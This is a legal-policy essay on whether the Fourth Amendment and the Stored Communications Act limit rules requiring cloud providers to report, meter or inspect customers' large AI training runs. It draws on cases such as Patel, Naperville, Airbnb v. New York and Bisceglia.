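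Several federal appeals courts have held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in an internet address, because the address itself conveys nothing of substance. In *United States v. Soybel* (2021), one of those courts distinguished *Carpenter*, reasoning that a phone generates location records passively, while a user must act to generate internet data. *Chatrie* weakens that distinction, because the majority gave little weight to the fact that users had turned on Google's service. Google also used internet addresses to help locate phones.

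A log of the IP address used for every login by a named researcher could show when she works from home and when she travels. The January 2024 proposal would have required such a log for foreign accounts. The government would answer that an IP address usually identifies a city or an office network, not a room. Any privacy right in the log would also belong more to the researcher than to her employer. A drafter who only needs to know where an account comes from can ask for the IP address used to open it and leave out the log.

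### Power and network readings

An invoice doesn't show whether the customer trained a model or answered users' queries, but detailed readings of power use and network traffic might. In a large training run, thousands of chips work through the same step, exchange results and begin the next, so their power use and network traffic tend to rise and fall together. Query traffic varies with how many people are using the service. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could probably use billing information and basic technical data to classify the work and measure its size. They thought providers could not learn finer details, such as what data a developer used or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

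The closest precedent on metering is the Seventh Circuit's *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). The city's electricity utility installed meters that residents could not opt out of. The meters recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes, and the utility kept the readings for up to three years. A refrigerator, a television and a grow light each draw power in a recognisable pattern, so the readings could show when people slept, ate or left the house. The court held that collecting them was a search. It relied on *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), which held that agents had searched a home by measuring the heat coming off it.

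Naperville argued that residents had voluntarily shared the data. The Seventh Circuit answered that the utility belonged to the city, so there was no third party. It also doubted that anyone accepts near-constant monitoring by having electricity at home. The court wrote that "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all".

The city still won because the search was reasonable. Since nobody was investigating a crime, the court could weigh the intrusion against the public benefit without requiring a warrant. Utility staff collected the data without entering anyone's home, and the city had promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges also noted that using too much electricity was not a crime in Naperville. The public benefits were faster repairs after power cuts, cheaper electricity and a more stable grid. The judges warned that collecting data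 at shorter intervals, or giving the police easier access to it, could change the result.

A developer could rely on that warning. A Naperville meter takes 5,760 readings in 60 days. A data centre that records each chip's power once a second would collect about 100 billion readings from 20,000 chips in the same period. An agency that reads them to catch developers who failed to file reports would also have an enforcement purpose, which Naperville's utility lacked.

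However, the Seventh Circuit's reasoning starts from the privacy of the home, and a data centre is the provider's own industrial building. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed environmental officials to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, partly because the pictures revealed no intimate details. A cloud provider also owns its chips and meters them for its own reasons, such as preventing overheating. Naperville's residents challenged the city's original collection of the data, whereas a demand for readings that a cloud provider already keeps looks more like *United States v. McIntyre* (2011). In that case, which the Seventh Circuit distinguished, the Eighth Circuit ruled against a suspect whose ordinary meter readings police had obtained from a utility.

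A court would probably not treat a demand for hourly power totals as a search. The developer's claim gets stronger as the readings become detailed enough to reveal its model's design. If a rule only needs to distinguish training from other work, it should require the least detailed readings that can do so and bar their use for any other purpose.

### Job names and logs

When a customer starts a program on rented chips, the provider's scheduling system records a job. The provider generates some of the record, such as the job number, the start time or a note that a chip failed. The customer writes the rest, including the job's name and the messages the program prints. A name like "bio-filter-test-3" hints at the purpose of the work, and the messages can include the names of data files, the model's error rate after each step, and samples of its output.

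The government could argue that the customer typed the job name into the provider's system for the system to act on, as a caller dials a number. Support engineers may also read the logs when a job crashes. The customer would compare the job name to the subject line of an email, which lawyers generally treat as part of the message even though the provider's computers handle it. The customer has the better argument for the program's own messages, because the provider does not need them to run or bill for the job. The question is closer for a short job name. A drafter can avoid the issue by requesting the provider's job number and times and omitting every field the customer can type in.

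### Code, training data and weights

A developer's files have the best claim to protection. Lu bases this claim on encryption, which scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. Customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep their own keys. They can also pay for "confidential computing", in which the hardware shields data from the provider even during processing. Courts have long protected the contents of a locked briefcase, and at least one federal trial court has compared encrypted files to items in opaque containers. Lu adds that customers who encrypt their files have a stronger claim than phone users whose location the carrier logs automatically, because the customers have deliberately concealed something.

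Orin Kerr disagreed in a 2001 article, arguing that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy because it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language. In his view, the Fourth Amendment limits how the government obtains a message, not whether it can decipher it. If agents lawfully seize a letter in a rare language, they do not conduct another search by translating it. Lu reports the usual reply that encryption keeps people out as a lock does, because a clever reader can learn a language or break a simple cipher but cannot guess a modern key.

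Kerr's argument matters most when the government already has the encrypted file. It does not give officials a right to take the file from a provider's server. If the file is private because it is a stored document, then a developer who never encrypted it has the same privacy right, and Lu's emphasis on encryption is too narrow. *Chatrie* supports this view, because the U.S. Supreme Court treated emails, documents and photographs on Google's servers as things a user reasonably regards as his own, without asking whether he had encrypted them. Encryption would still help a developer show that it had shared nothing with the provider, and a provider without the key can hand over only unreadable data.

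The government can still distinguish *Chatrie*, because the majority was describing what people ordinarily do on their phones. Few people rent 20,000 chips, and a developer could in principle buy its own instead. But the passage on stored documents depends on whose documents they are, and a trained model belongs to its developer at least as clearly as a holiday photograph belongs to the person who took it.

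Officials might also argue that the customer consented by accepting the provider's terms of service. Kerr's review of the cases shows that courts disagree. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a man had consented to Microsoft's search of his stored files because Microsoft's terms let it examine and disclose them to enforce its rules. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit protected a customer's emails even though the provider's terms gave it access to them. A New York judge took a middle position in *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), finding consent only where the terms clearly warned that the provider would help the police. Kerr thinks that terms of service should not decide whether a customer consented.

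Lu expects cloud customers to be on the protected side of this split, because none of the three largest providers says in its terms that it will monitor customers' content for law enforcement. Many of the decisions for the government also involved customers who had breached the terms by uploading images of child sexual abuse, whereas a developer training a lawful model has breached nothing. *Chatrie* also helps customers, because the majority was not persuaded by the dissent's point that Google told users it might share their data with the police. However, the majority complained that Google's prompt had left this out, so a prominent warning might still count against a customer. If a compute rule forced every provider to add such a warning, a customer could quote the Seventh Circuit's remark about choices imposed by fiat.

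### When the developer is a company

Most customers that can afford 20,000 chips are companies, but the reasoning in both location cases is about people, whose movements can reveal visits to a psychiatrist or a political meeting. The government would argue that compute records therefore fall outside *Carpenter* however detailed they are, and it would cite *Morton Salt* on the limited privacy of corporations.

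That argument is convincing for usage records, whose protection depends on what they reveal about someone's life, but much weaker for private files. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officers took a company's books without authority, and the Supreme Court barred the government from using what it learned from them. The Court did not ask whether the books exposed anybody's private affairs. Justice Gorsuch's property approach would suit companies even better, since a company can own papers and effects without having a private life.

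A researcher who rents chips in her own name can make the personal arguments directly. Lu notes that training data in health and finance often contains identifiable information, but a developer cannot resist a demand by invoking its patients' or customers' rights. Those people would have to object themselves, and they are unlikely to know that a demand exists.

### When the developer is abroad

A foreign developer may have no Fourth Amendment claim even to its model weights. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez*, American agents searched a man's homes in Mexico while he was in jail in California. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the Amendment protects "the people", meaning those who belong to the national community or have developed a sufficient connection with it, and that a few days in an American jail did not create such a connection.

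The cloud case differs because the developer's files may be in Virginia. Justice Kennedy, whose vote Rehnquist needed for a majority, wrote separately that he put little weight on the phrase "the people". He stressed that a warrant made no sense in Mexico, where no American judge had authority and ideas of privacy might differ. Neither problem arises when officials serve a demand on an American company about servers in the United States.

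Later decisions still favour the government. In *United States v. Mohamud* (2016), the government had collected emails inside the United States while monitoring a foreigner overseas. The Ninth Circuit treated the target's location as decisive, not where the data was collected. The Supreme Court also said, in a 2020 free speech case, that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the Constitution. A foreign developer would be better protected if an American subsidiary rented the chips and owned the files, because an American corporation can invoke the Fourth Amendment.

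A rule limited to foreign customers is therefore unlikely to face a successful constitutional challenge from those customers, provided officials can identify them correctly. An American start-up keeps its rights even if a provider wrongly records it as foreign because its founder logs in from Toronto. A sensible rule would require officials to stop reading an account's protected files once they have reason to think its owner is American.

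### Demands for everyone above a line

Officials who do not know whose records they want can ask the provider which customers used more than a given amount of compute.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) did something similar in Kentucky in 1970. A small bank in Middlesboro had sent the Federal Reserve 400 hundred-dollar bills, in two batches of $20,000. The bills were paper-thin and disintegrating, as if someone had stored them badly for years. In the previous 11 months, the bank had sent only 218 hundred-dollar bills. An IRS agent suspected untaxed money, and when the bank's employees could not tell him who had deposited the bills, he served a "John Doe" summons, which demands records about a person the government cannot name. A district court narrowed the summons to one month's deposit slips for cash deposits that were either $20,000, or $5,000 or more and included hundred-dollar bills.

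In *United States v. Bisceglia* (1975), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the tax statute allowed a summons for information about unnamed customers. The bank also raised a Fourth Amendment argument, which Chief Justice Burger rejected in a footnote. He wrote that the summons, as narrowed, was at least as specific as the cash reports in *California Bankers*. That comparison treats such a summons as closely similar to a standing duty to report.

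Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Powell, agreed only because the agent was investigating one suspicious event and almost certainly one depositor. He left open whether the IRS could use such a summons to explore a general problem. Justice Stewart, dissenting, thought the majority had already allowed that. He wrote that if the IRS could demand the names behind any large or unusual deposit, the reporting law Congress passed in 1970 was "largely redundant", because the agency could send every bank a summons at regular intervals.

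Congress tightened the procedure in 1976. The IRS must now persuade a judge that the summons concerns a particular person or an identifiable group, that it has a reasonable basis for suspecting a breach of tax law, and that the information is not readily available elsewhere. Only the IRS appears at this hearing. In 2016 it used the procedure against Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that had millions of customers while fewer than a thousand taxpayers a year were reporting bitcoin gains. The first summons covered every American customer who had made a transaction over three years. The IRS later narrowed it to accounts above the $20,000 threshold, and a court enforced that version after shortening the list of documents Coinbase had to produce.

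James Harper, the customer who challenged the demand, had received most of his bitcoin as pay for consulting work. According to the trial court's opinion on FindLaw, he says he declared it and had emptied the account by 2016. The First Circuit (2024) rejected each of his claims on appeal. Mondaq's *First Circuit Adds Another Notch to the IRS Belt* notes that the judges followed *Miller* and also pointed out that Coinbase's terms warned customers about disclosure to law enforcement. Harper also argued that he should have had a chance to be heard. Baker McKenzie's *There Is Nothing Wrong with the IRS Serving John Doe Summonses* (2024) explains that this argument failed because the IRS was only gathering facts and had not ruled on his rights or liabilities.

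Harper then took his case, renamed *Harper v. O'Donnell*, to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear it. In the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Harper v. O'Donnell Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), his lawyers asked whether officials need a warrant for records that the customer owns by contract, or that let the government follow his future behaviour. The second point arises because anyone who learns a person's bitcoin address can watch its later transactions on a public ledger. Officials with a cloud account number would have to make another demand to see the customer's later activity. A supporting brief, the *Harper v. O'Donnell Amicus Brief* (2025), likened the summons to the general warrants that British officials used in the American colonies, because the IRS had no probable cause to suspect any of the customers.

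The Bureau of Industry and Security could use standing customer records in the same way. Each quarter, it could ask every large provider to name the accounts that had rented more than 20,000 chips. That would give it most of what a provider's threshold report contains, without a reporting rule. The list would omit developers that own their chips. Unlike the reports in the September 2024 proposal, it would arrive too late to show what anyone was planning. Sending every provider the same quarterly demand would also look like a rule that needed public comment, under the reasoning in the $200 cash-report case.

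The wording of a demand also affects its legality. A provider can find every account above 20,000 chips by searching its billing system. If officials asked for every customer whose code contained a certain function, the provider would have to search everyone's files. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), federal investigators made this second kind of request in September 2025, when they obtained a warrant and asked OpenAI to identify a user who had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Courts disagree about whether even a warrant is enough for such searches. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit held that a geofence warrant was an unconstitutional general warrant.

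Blackmun's distinction between investigating and exploring is the harder problem for a demand based on chip counts. Renting 20,000 chips is legal and, unlike a bundle of rotting banknotes, suggests no wrongdoing. But if a separate law required developers to report their large runs, officials could compare the provider's list with those reports and ask about the customers missing from them. That would resemble the Coinbase inquiry, in which the gap between the number of customers and the number of tax filings gave the IRS its reason to ask.

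## Checking the provider's own rights and role

When officials ask a cloud provider to name every account above 20,000 chips, the customers on the list probably have no Fourth Amendment claim. The provider may have one, because the list comes from its own records and the Amendment protects a company's papers as well as a person's. If a rule makes the provider look through customers' files, a court may treat it as a government agent, meaning that its search counts as the government's own because the government compelled or directed it. The customers could then challenge the search.

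### The motel register

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car, dates of stay, room, price and method of payment. Guests who paid cash, arrived without a reservation or stayed less than 12 hours also had to show photo identification. The hotel had to keep the record for 90 days and show it to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

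In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), a group of motel owners challenged only the duty to show police their registers, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. Justice Sotomayor assumed in the city's favour that officers inspected registers to check that hotels were keeping them, not to investigate crimes. Such an inspection, called an administrative search, doesn't need an ordinary warrant. But the business must have a chance to get the demand reviewed before complying (precompliance review), and Los Angeles offered no such chance. Police could arrest an owner on the spot for refusing. Sotomayor wrote that even if officers had searched a motel ten times a day for three months and found nothing wrong, its owner could refuse them only at his own peril.

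Precompliance review need not burden the government much. An officer can fill in an administrative subpoena himself, and an administrative law judge can hear any objection. Sotomayor expected few owners to object. An officer who reasonably suspects that an owner will alter the register can guard it until the hearing.

The U.S. Supreme Court added that its opinion did not call into question the duty to keep the register. Under *Patel* and *California Bankers*, the government can probably make a provider keep standing customer records, but it can't punish the provider for refusing to open them on demand. A rule that gave a provider ten days to produce a customer's file would satisfy *Patel* if the provider could take its objection to a judge within the ten days and owed no fine while it waited for an answer.

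Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought it reasonable for an officer to look through one book at a motel's front desk. He also warned that a dishonest motel could use the delay caused by an objection to write false entries. The majority replied that officers who need surprise can get a warrant from a judge without telling the owner. Cloud records raise the same concern, because a provider could delete usage logs while its objection was pending. A compute rule could address this by requiring the provider to preserve the records as soon as the demand arrives.

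Hotels also remain free to show officers their registers. Cloud providers have less freedom to cooperate because the Stored Communications Act restricts what they may disclose.

### Is cloud computing closely regulated?

Los Angeles also argued that hotels are a closely regulated industry. Owners in such industries have so little expectation of privacy that officials may inspect without a warrant or precompliance review. The Supreme Court has recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards.

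Sotomayor refused to add hotels to the list of closely regulated industries. Criminals use hotels, but she saw nothing inherent in running one that poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". The city's hotels had to hold licences, collect taxes, post their rates and change the linen between guests, but she thought these rules were too ordinary to set hotels apart from other businesses. If such rules were enough, she wrote, it would be hard to imagine a business that did not qualify. She cited a brief supporting the motel owners from Google, now one of the largest cloud providers. *Opinion analysis* concluded that the Court appeared to have narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries.

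Cloud computing would probably not count as a closely regulated industry today. Nobody needs a federal licence to rent out computers, and the modern industry dates only from about 2006, when Amazon began renting its servers. Export controls and privacy laws bind providers, but they also bind many other companies. A compute rule is unlikely to make the industry closely regulated by itself. Sotomayor remarked that Los Angeles had "wisely" not argued that its register law made hotels closely regulated.

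The government's best answer comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case. The Court said that a long history of regulation cannot be essential, because otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. Officials could make the same argument about the most capable AI models. It is stronger against developers than against cloud providers, since a provider rents machines much as a hotel rents rooms, and any danger comes from what a few customers do with them.

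Scalia would have judged what owners expect when they enter a business by how long, how thoroughly and how widely governments have regulated it. Lower courts had already applied the exception to pharmacies, nursing homes, barbershops and rabbit dealers. If Congress one day licensed large data centres and had them inspected regularly, a court might accept that their owners knew to expect inspections.

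Even then, the government would have to meet three further conditions: it must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the scheme must be certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant. A demand for the same few fields every quarter would probably be regular enough, whereas Los Angeles had let officers choose which hotels to search and when. Necessity would be harder to show, because if the rule already requires providers to preserve their records, a short delay for a judge's review would do the government little harm.

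### New York's demand for every host

New York City tried to avoid individual demands altogether. In 2018 its council unanimously passed an ordinance to catch illegal short-term rentals. State law bars most apartment rentals of less than 30 days unless a permanent resident stays in the home. Every month, platforms such as Airbnb would have had to send the city's enforcement office a report on each short-term rental, containing:

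- its address, and whether the guest took the whole home or part of it
- the host's name, address, telephone number and email address
- the web address of the listing
- the number of days rented
- the platform's fees, any rent it collected for the host, and details of the account it paid

The duty covered every host, whether or not anyone suspected a violation. For each missing or inaccurate record, the platform would owe up to $1,500 or its fees from that listing over the past year, whichever was greater. The judge calculated that Airbnb would have owed more than $1 billion under the city's first reading of the penalty if it had refused to comply in 2016. The city then adopted a narrower reading. Airbnb could still have been fined $360 million under that reading, based on activity in 2015, according to *Fourth Amendment Limits NYC’s Demands for Airbnb Customer Records*, on Eric Goldman's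 blog.

Airbnb and a competitor, HomeAway, sued. In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (2019), Judge Paul Engelmayer of the Southern District of New York issued a preliminary injunction a month before the ordinance was due to take effect. The city had argued that the data belonged to the hosts, so the platforms had no privacy interest in it. Engelmayer replied that *Patel* had settled this, because the motel's register also consisted of facts about guests. A platform has its own reasons to keep such records private, since competitors could exploit them and customers might leave if it shared their data. Its privacy policy warned hosts that it might disclose their data to the authorities, but that could weaken only the hosts' expectation of privacy, not the company's.

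Data Protection Report (2019) also emphasised that the ruling protected the companies' privacy rather than the users'. A cloud provider could rely on the ruling to protect its invoices and usage totals, even though its customers probably have no rights in those records under the 1976 *Miller* decision. The customers would benefit only if the provider chose to sue, and a provider that wants a regulator's goodwill may choose not to.

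Engelmayer compared each monthly report to an administrative subpoena, which must be limited in scope, relevant and specific. The city's case was stronger because no official would enter the platforms' premises and because the ordinance listed the data "with commendable precision", leaving officials no choice about what to demand. But he called the scale of the demand "breathtaking". Airbnb alone had handled more than 700,000 bookings in the city in 2016, and the duty to report had no end date. The city also had not shown that narrower methods failed, as it had sent the two platforms only 15 subpoenas in total.

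The ordinance also gave platforms no precompliance review. The city suggested that the lawsuit itself could serve as that review. Engelmayer replied that the suit tested the ordinance as written and did not let a platform contest a particular month's demand. He also thought the demand would probably fail such a review. If New York could do this, he wrote, it could presumably also make doctors submit all their patient records every month to help it find billing fraud.

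### Why the bank reports survived

The ruling at first seems hard to reconcile with *California Bankers*, which upheld regular reports on customers who were not under suspicion. Engelmayer called New York's precedents "far afield" and found that the city had cited no decision that approved collecting business records on such a scale without suspicion or tailoring.

The two results are easiest to reconcile if the threshold made the difference. The banks reported only unusually large cash transactions, while the platforms would have reported nearly all their business in the city. This contrast was also Judge Biery's strongest point against the $200 cash reports in Texas. The New York ruling is a trial judge's prediction of how the case would end, and it doesn't bind any other court.

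The parties settled in 2020, before a final judgment. The Habitat Group reports that Airbnb agreed to drop its suit and supply data under a narrower law if the city council passed it. The new law required quarterly rather than monthly reports, and only on qualifying listings. The version the council adopted leaves out listings booked for just a few nights in a quarter. No court ruled on whether these changes fixed the constitutional problem, but they made the required reports more like the bank reports.

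In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected a rider's Fourth Amendment challenge to a Los Angeles requirement that scooter rental companies send the city their scooters' locations, without riders' names. The court reasoned that the rider had voluntarily given his location to the company. *Chatrie* weakens that reasoning, which resembles the government's argument about Google's users. *Sanchez* is also of little help in determining providers' own rights, because no scooter company was a party. Those companies also needed the city's permission to operate on its streets, whereas cloud providers need no comparable permit.

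Suppose a cloud provider has 300,000 accounts, five of which have rented enough chips to cross a compute threshold. A rule requiring a monthly copy of the whole customer list would resemble New York's ordinance. At a penalty of $1,500 per record, withholding one month's list would cost the provider $450 million. A rule requiring a report on only the five accounts would resemble the cash-reporting rules, and withholding that report would cost $7,500.

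Courts have not settled whether even the shorter report needs precompliance review. The Supreme Court did not require it for the cash reports, but Judge Engelmayer read *Patel* as requiring it for recurring demands. A drafter can avoid the dispute by letting a provider file an objection before the deadline and suspending penalties until a neutral decision-maker has ruled on it.

### When a provider searches for the government

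The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. If a provider reads a customer's files for its own reasons, it may break its contract, but it does not violate the Amendment. The Amendment does apply when the government has the provider conduct the search.

The leading Supreme Court decision is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal regulators had required railways to test crews for alcohol and drugs after serious accidents, and had permitted tests in some other cases. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment to both kinds of test. It covered the optional tests because regulators had removed legal obstacles to them, made clear that they preferred testing, and shown that they wanted the results. The Court then upheld the tests as reasonable because of the need for safety. So if a court finds that a company acted for the government, the company's search must meet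 the Amendment's standards, but it can still be lawful.

The Supreme Court has not given a general test for government agents, so the federal appeals courts have written their own, which Lu summarises:

| Appeals courts | What they ask |
|---|---|
| Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | Did the government know of the search and accept it, and did the private party mean to help the government or to serve its own ends? |
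| First Circuit | How far did the government start, join or control the search, and whose interests did the private party mainly aim to serve? |
| Sixth and Eighth Circuits | Did the private party perform a public function, act under compulsion, or cooperate with the government? One of these is enough. |

Most of the recent decisions concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires an online provider that has actual knowledge of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit organisation that passes the reports to the police. The law does not require providers to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for the material, but Google does. Its software turns each uploaded file into a hash, a string of characters that identifies the file, and compares it with the hashes of images that Google staff have already identified as abuse. Google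 sent the centre 547,875 reports in 2020.

In *United States v. William Miller* (2020), a Sixth Circuit case unrelated to the 1976 *Miller* case about bank records, a defendant argued that the reporting law had made Google a government agent. As Lu explains, the court disagreed because Google had chosen to search, and the law required it to report what it found but did not compel or encourage the search itself. Other appeals courts have reached the same result.

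Courts have also readily accepted providers' explanations for searching. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose. Lu criticises the tests for relying on a company's motives, which are hard to establish when it wants both to protect its reputation and help the police. A business reason may not always be enough, since the Tenth Circuit has held that a private party with some purpose of its own can still be a government agent.

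### Files that no employee has opened

Even if the provider searched as a private party, officials may need a warrant to search further than it did. The rule comes from *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Employees of a freight company opened a damaged package, found white powder in plastic bags and called a federal agent, who examined the package himself. The Supreme Court held that the agent needed no warrant to repeat their inspection, because it was virtually certain that he would learn nothing more than they had.

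Appeals courts disagree about whether this covers a file that only software has checked. In *William Miller*, the Sixth Circuit held that a detective could open files without a warrant when their hashes matched images Google's staff had viewed, because it considered the match reliable enough to make the contents virtually certain. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit required a warrant because nobody at Google had looked at the defendant's own files before an official opened them.

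The Fifth Circuit had already taken the Sixth's position, and the Second and Fourth have since sided with the Ninth. In *United States v. Richard Brillhart* (July 2026), the Eleventh Circuit joined the courts that require no warrant. Judge Newsom reasoned that two files with the same hash are the same file, so an officer who opens the second only confirms what a Google employee saw in the first.

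Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026) showed how much this depends on an exact match. Google's video software had flagged about 220 of Johnson's files. It could also flag clips that were only similar to a known video or contained part of one. The judges said they knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a substitute for a person's review. They left the question open and upheld the conviction, partly because a magistrate had told the detective that he needed no warrant.

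A system for recognising dangerous AI work would have even less to match. Google can compare an image with one that an employee has seen, but nobody has seen an earlier copy of a new model, so software that flagged a training run as suspicious would be making a prediction. If officials opened the customer's files because of that prediction, they would probably learn a great deal that the provider did not know, and even the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would do little to justify the search.

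### Reporting a threshold from billing records

The effect of these rules depends heavily on how a compute rule is drafted. The simplest draft would make a provider report any customer whose rented chips could have performed more than 10²⁶ operations in a quarter. The provider would search its own billing records without opening customers' files, so the closest comparison is the duty to report known abuse images. The comparison is inexact because the provider would have to calculate which customers to report, and the duty to report abuse images applies only once a provider has actual knowledge of them.

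The customer would probably lose even if a court treated the provider as a government agent, because the Supreme Court rejected a bank depositor's claim even on that assumption in *Miller* (1976). The provider's own objection would also be weak if few customers exceeded the reporting threshold and the provider could contest a demand before paying a penalty.

A developer could split one run between several accounts, each below the threshold, which makes it difficult to decide how far the provider must look. The rule could require the provider to combine accounts that share an owner or a payment method, and the provider would still be searching only its own records. If it also had to combine accounts that were working on the same model, it might have to examine the customers' work.

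### Installing monitoring to detect training

A more ambitious draft might require providers to install software that detects training from power use or network traffic. The provider would then collect information because the law required it to, which would probably satisfy the Sixth Circuit's compulsion test. The government's knowledge and control would count heavily under the other tests. Lu thinks a provider would have difficulty claiming an independent business purpose for detailed monitoring that began only when a law required it.

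Customers would still have to show that the monitoring revealed something protected. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court assumed that the telephone company had acted as an agent of the police when it recorded the numbers the suspect dialed, but still ruled against him. A cloud customer would probably also lose a challenge to the monitoring of hourly power totals, but might win if the readings were much more detailed.

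The provider would have a stronger objection to building a new instrument to observe customers than to filing a billing report. *California Bankers* approved the copying of cheques that many banks already copied, and it did not involve building such an instrument. If officials attached their own device to the provider's machines, the provider could also argue that they had physically intruded on its property, which is a search in itself. A drafter can reduce both problems by using readings that providers already collect.

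### Inspecting workloads for dangerous capability

The most intrusive draft would require providers to examine customers' code, data or models for signs of dangerous capability. Congress expressly left this kind of duty to search out of the child-abuse law. A provider that complied would very likely be acting as a government agent, and it would be searching the material with the strongest claim to Fourth Amendment protection.

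The government could cite *Skinner* and argue that public safety makes the inspections reasonable without a warrant. However, the railway rules in that case specified what to test for and which accidents made testing compulsory. A provider judging whether a half-trained model might become dangerous would have no comparable standard. Railway workers also knew they were entering a heavily regulated industry, while a cloud customer might never learn that an inspection took place.

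If a provider cannot decrypt a customer's work, it cannot inspect that work without first writing software to do so. Lu argues that an order to write that software would violate the First Amendment, because code is expression and the government may not compel a company to speak. Airbnb made a different compelled-speech claim against New York. It objected to a notice telling hosts that they consented to disclosure, and Engelmayer was not inclined to accept the claim. An order to write decryption software would demand far more of a company than a notice does.

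A drafter might instead let providers decide whether to inspect, and require them to report only what they already know. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2024 proposal came close to this. Lu thinks it would not have made providers government agents, because it did not require them to monitor or scan. Her reading fits the duty as written, but the proposal defined knowledge so broadly that a cautious provider might have searched anyway. It would help to state, as the child-abuse law does, that providers need not search, or to limit the duty to actual knowledge.

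Officials would also have to give providers a real choice about whether to inspect customers' models. If officials offered immunity to providers that did so, and made clear that they expected the results, a customer could compare the arrangement to the optional railway tests. When a provider reported something it had found in a search made for its own reasons, officials could safely repeat what its employees had done, but they should get a warrant before opening any file that those employees had not read.

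## Checking the Stored Communications Act

The Fourth Amendment probably does not prevent officials from obtaining a cloud customer's invoices, but the Stored Communications Act of 1986 may. The Act bars most cloud providers from giving customer records to the government unless an exception applies, and no exception clearly covers a routine report on who is training a large model. A provider's threshold report could therefore be unlawful until Congress changes the statute.

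### Which providers the Act covers

The Act covers two kinds of business. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages. A remote computing service, under section 2711 of the federal criminal code, provides "computer storage or processing services" to the public over a network. The Senate committee that reported the bill in 1986 had in mind hospitals and banks that sent data to an outside company's computers for processing. A developer that rents 20,000 chips does much the same thing with far more data.

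In its January 2024 proposal, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security defined the covered services as any that provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", including servers dedicated to a single customer. Nearly every company inside that definition sells storage or processing. The definition also makes it hard for a provider that rents out whole machines to argue that it supplies only equipment and that the customer does the processing.

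AI chat services are a less certain case. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers on a panel at a 2026 privacy conference thought many of these services probably counted as remote computing services, but acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated. That risk seems smaller for chip rental, which is closer to the business that Congress knew in 1986.

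The requirement to serve the public also excludes some providers. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), UOP had let its consultants use its internal email and then gave their messages to a newspaper. A federal court in Illinois held that the Act did not forbid this, because UOP offered email only to people working for it. The Justice Department treats a service as public if anyone who follows the sign-up procedure and pays the fee can use it.

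A developer's own data centre fails that test because it doesn't sell computing to anyone. A cluster that an operator builds for one developer and offers to no one else probably fails too. An operator that negotiates long leases with a few large developers is harder to classify. It turns most people away, but a service open to the public can also exclude most people by charging a high price. The Act may therefore protect the customer of an ordinary public cloud but not a developer using a private cluster for a much larger run. A drafter could require the private cluster's owner to report its tenant's usage without changing the Act, but would need an exception to require the same of Amazon or Microsoft.

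The Act also restricts providers, not their customers. A developer may report its own training run no matter who owns the chips, so the September 2024 proposal for reports from developers did not conflict with the Act. The proposal's requirement that owners report large clusters did not conflict with it either, because the size of a provider's cluster is not information about a customer.

### What a provider may not hand over

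The ban is in section 2702 of the U.S. Code, *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010). A provider to the public may not knowingly divulge the contents of a customer's stored communications to anyone. For records about the customer, the ban covers only disclosure to a "governmental entity", meaning any federal, state or local agency. PolicyRisk's *Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications or Records* (2026), a summary updated in April, still lists both bans. A state cannot get around them by passing its own reporting law, because the federal Act would override it.

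The U.S. Code lets a provider disclose customer records:

- when officials use the legal process set out in section 2703
- with the customer's consent
- when it needs to do so to run the service or protect its own rights or property
- in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury
- to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, with a report of child sexual abuse
- to anyone who is not a governmental entity

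Congress added another exception in 2018 for certain orders from foreign governments. The emergency exception would apply if a provider discovered a customer attacking a hospital's computers, and the property exception would apply if the customer was attacking the provider itself, but neither covers a lawful training run of any size.

Under the January proposal, a foreign reseller could lawfully report its customer's training run to the American provider because the Act allows disclosure to private parties, but the provider would need an exception before passing the report to BIS. Agencies can also buy data on the open market. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that such purchases from data brokers are legal and that civil rights groups want Congress to restrict them. But a regulator can hardly rely on cloud companies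 to sell their customers' usage records. If it ordered them to send the records to a private contractor, customers would argue that the contractor was receiving them on the agency's behalf.

A customer can sue a provider that knowingly breaks the rules. The minimum award is $1,000, although two federal appeals courts require proof of some actual loss first. A criminal defendant cannot have evidence excluded merely because officials obtained it in violation of the Act. The restrictions therefore depend heavily on providers refusing improper demands. Under the January proposal, a provider that refused could have faced civil or criminal penalties.

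### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

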